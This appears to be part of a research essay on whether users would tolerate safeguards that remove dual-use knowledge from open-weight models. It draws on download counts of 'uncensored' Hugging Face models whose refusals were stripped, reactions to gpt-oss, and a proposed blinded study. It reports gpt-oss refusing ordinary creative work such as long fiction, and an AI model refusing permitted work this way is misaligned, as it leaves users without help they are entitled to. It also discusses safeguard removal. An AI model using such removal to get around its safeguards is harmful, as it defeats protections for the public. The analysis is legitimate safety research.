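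Some users of open-weight language models look for versions that don't refuse requests. Hugging Face hosts thousands of these "uncensored" models, modified and uploaded by other users. Sokhansanj's *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) adds up the downloads of models found by searching the site for labels such as "uncensored". 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) covers a later period and separates original modified models from repackaged copies. *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity* (2024) lists downloads for an official Meta chat model and one uncensored version of it. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports how many models on the site had their refusals removed with one popular technique.

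| Source | Date | Modified models | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity* | 23 September 2024 | 1,257 monthly downloads of one version of Llama 2 7B Chat | 627,494 monthly downloads of the official version |
| Sokhansanj | Up to 9 September 2025 | 43.1 million downloads of 8,608 models | 38.4 million downloads of one ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
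| 10a Labs | January 2024 to March 2026 | 3,471 originals and 8,164 repackaged copies | No download totals |
| Michigan Public | May 2026 | More than 6,000 models | About 600 in 2024 |

The modified models that Sokhansanj found had tens of millions of downloads, a small part of the activity on Hugging Face. Together, they had only slightly more downloads than one popular ordinary model, and they made up about 0.4 percent of the more than 2 million models on the site. The figures for Meta's model differ by a factor of about 500, but they cover only one of its modified versions.

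Download counts don't measure how many people use a model, because someone who runs it on a new rented computer each day may download it each time, while someone who keeps a copy downloads it once. Sokhansanj had no download figures for 837 of the models, which makes the total too low. But the total may also include models that nobody had modified to remove refusals, because the search terms included "roleplay".

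In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) counted 11,598 uncensored models, using the term for any model that lacks safeguards. One of them, with more than 19 million downloads, is Mistral-7B-v0.1, a base model that its developer released without training it to refuse. The figures therefore don't show how many people chose a model to avoid refusals.

The growing number of modified models is weak evidence of growing demand, because software released in late 2025 made them much easier to produce. 10a Labs found about 89 new originals per month before the software's release and about 338 per month afterwards.

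#### Refusals and missing knowledge

Removing refusals doesn't change what a model knows. An uncensored version of a model that had never learned dual-use virology would attempt every virology question and still get most of them wrong.

The download counts are therefore decent evidence that some users dislike refusals, but weak evidence about whether users dislike missing knowledge. A better test would count the models that people have retrained on a subject the developer removed, and the downloads of those models, but none of these studies does that.

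Some users of open-weight models appear to want dual-use help with cybersecurity. 10a Labs found 1,643 public software projects that use or recommend uncensored models, of which 16 percent were cybersecurity tools and 37 percent were general chatbots. The people who built the cybersecurity tools would probably have noticed if a developer had removed cybersecurity knowledge from the underlying models.

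10a Labs doesn't describe a similar group of biology tools. However, it searched a website where programmers share code, and programmers are more likely to build a hacking tool than a laboratory assistant. A language model classified 25 percent of the projects as explicitly malicious, so part of the demand comes from people the safeguards are supposed to stop. 10a Labs didn't check the model's classifications against human judgement.

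### The reception of gpt-oss

The gpt-oss models might seem a better test, since OpenAI filtered hazardous biology out of their pretraining data. Reactions to their release in August 2025 were mixed, according to VentureBeat's *The initial reactions to OpenAI's landmark open source gpt-oss models*. Willison (2025) called them "very impressive" in *OpenAI's new open weight (Apache 2) models are really good*, published on the day of the release, citing OpenAI's own benchmark results. A few days later, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected other people's reports in *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*. He concluded that the models were good at the kinds of reasoning they were meant for but had little knowledge of the world, and that many users found their safety mechanisms obtrusive.

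Comments from individual users fit that summary. In a Hugging Face discussion titled *gpt-oss is actually good. even on less common benchmark*, one user's list of main weaknesses included "VERY low broad knowledge", poor creative work and "ubiquitous and absurd refusals". In another discussion, *gpt-oss120b does not actually support 131072 output tokens*, a user complained that the model had cited OpenAI's policies when refusing to write a long piece of fiction, and predicted that such restrictions would drive people to versions without refusals. This is only one person's opinion, but it supports the view that the download counts mostly reflect a dislike of refusals.

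None of these complaints mentions virology or another filtered field. But they are a handful of comments from people who chose to post, and a virologist could easily have complained elsewhere.

The biology filter probably didn't cause gpt-oss's poor general knowledge, since O'Brien and colleagues' broad filter barely lowered MMLU scores. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News* wrote that gpt-oss seemed to have just enough knowledge to match o4-mini on the usual benchmarks, while almost all its other abilities were far below those of the best models. If so, OpenAI's other training choices probably matter much more than the filter.

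The reaction suggests that users can quickly notice a loss of knowledge that the main benchmarks miss, as long as the loss is broad. A narrow loss may be even harder to notice in a model known for its limited knowledge, because a virologist who gets a wrong answer from it has no particular reason to suspect a filter.

The popularity of gpt-oss-120b doesn't show that users accept ignorance of hazardous biology either, since Casper and colleagues describe the filtering as ineffective.

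### What professionals say

Professionals who do legitimate dual-use work could lose the most from removal-resistant safeguards. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told Michigan Public that models without guardrails have legitimate uses in cybersecurity research and in catching criminals. Samuel Hunter, a scientist at a counterterrorism research centre, said that police might use a modified model to simulate possible attacks.

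These statements support the claim that safeguards block answers some honest users need. But Schwartz and Hunter were describing what models without refusals are good for, and neither reported that a model had lost knowledge he needed. Their examples would work only if the model still had the relevant knowledge.

Michigan Public also reports that users of closed chatbots complain about refusals of innocuous requests. A scientist whose request is refused at least knows the safeguard is the problem, and can rephrase the question or try another model. A filtered model may instead give a confident wrong answer, as Rathi and Radford's models did when asked about botulism.

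The download studies counted files, and the gpt-oss reactions came from people who chose to write. None of this evidence comes from a survey asking biologists, clinicians or security researchers whether they had lost knowledge they needed.

### Interpreting the lack of complaints

One explanation for the lack of complaints about removed knowledge is that users don't miss it. Most people never ask about dual-use virology, and a specialist who does may rely on papers and colleagues. The other is that few people need the knowledge, and those who do can't tell a removed fact from an ordinary error. Language models make mistakes on all kinds of subjects, so a wrong answer about viral vectors doesn't look like the result of filtering.

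A rough calculation shows how little the silence reveals if the second explanation is right. The expected number of public complaints is

C = N × s × g × r × p

where N is the number of users, s is the share who work in the affected field, g is the share of those who run into a gap, r is the chance that they recognise it as missing knowledge, and p is the chance that they then complain publicly.

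Suppose a model has a million users and one in a thousand works in the affected field. Half of those specialists run into a gap in the model's knowledge, one in ten of that half recognises it, and one in a hundred of those who recognise it complains. The expected number of complaints is 0.5. If complaints are independent, there is a 61 percent chance of seeing none, even though 500 specialists ran into the gap. Someone who initially thought it 50 percent likely that users don't miss the knowledge should therefore raise that estimate only to about 62 percent after seeing no complaints.

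The result depends heavily on r. If specialists always recognised the gap, the expected number of complaints would rise to 5, and the chance of seeing none would fall below 1 percent. A lack of complaints would then be good evidence that users don't miss the knowledge. All these inputs are invented, and r is probably the hardest to guess.

Unlike missing knowledge, a refusal is obvious to everyone who gets one. If a model had a million users, a fifth of them met an unreasonable refusal, and one in a hundred of those complained, there would be 2,000 complaints. People will therefore discuss refusals online far more than missing knowledge, even if missing knowledge does more harm to the people it affects.

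Another, simpler explanation for language models is that few widely used ones have a demonstrated narrow capability loss, so most users have not had the chance to accept or reject one. The Stable Diffusion case shows that users of an open-weight model will complain about a filter's side effects when they can see them, but it can't show how virologists would respond.

### A study that would test acceptance

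A survey of randomly chosen users would include too few specialists to show how the safeguards affect them. If one user in a thousand is a virologist, a random sample of 2,000 would include about two on average, with a 14 percent chance of including none. Researchers would need to recruit virologists, clinicians and security researchers directly, along with a comparison group from unrelated fields such as law.

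They would also need two versions of the same model, one with the safeguard and one without, and an advance test to confirm that the narrow loss is real. The study could then run as follows:

1. Each participant uses both versions for two weeks each, in random order, without knowing which is which. They do their normal work with their usual tools, except that clinicians use the models only on past or invented cases.
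2. Participants mark answers they consider bad and say whether the cause seems to be a refusal, missing knowledge or an ordinary mistake.
3. Independent experts check a sample of all the answers, including those that nobody marked.
4. Participants choose which version they would keep. The researchers then explain the safeguard and ask them to choose again.

If specialists got equally useful help from both versions and had no preference, that would support the view that they don't miss the knowledge. If the experts found many more errors in the filtered version that the specialists had not marked, the specialists would be getting worse help without noticing. The second choice would show whether people accept the worse help once they know about it. Some virologists might well keep the safer version, especially if they could look up what it lacked.
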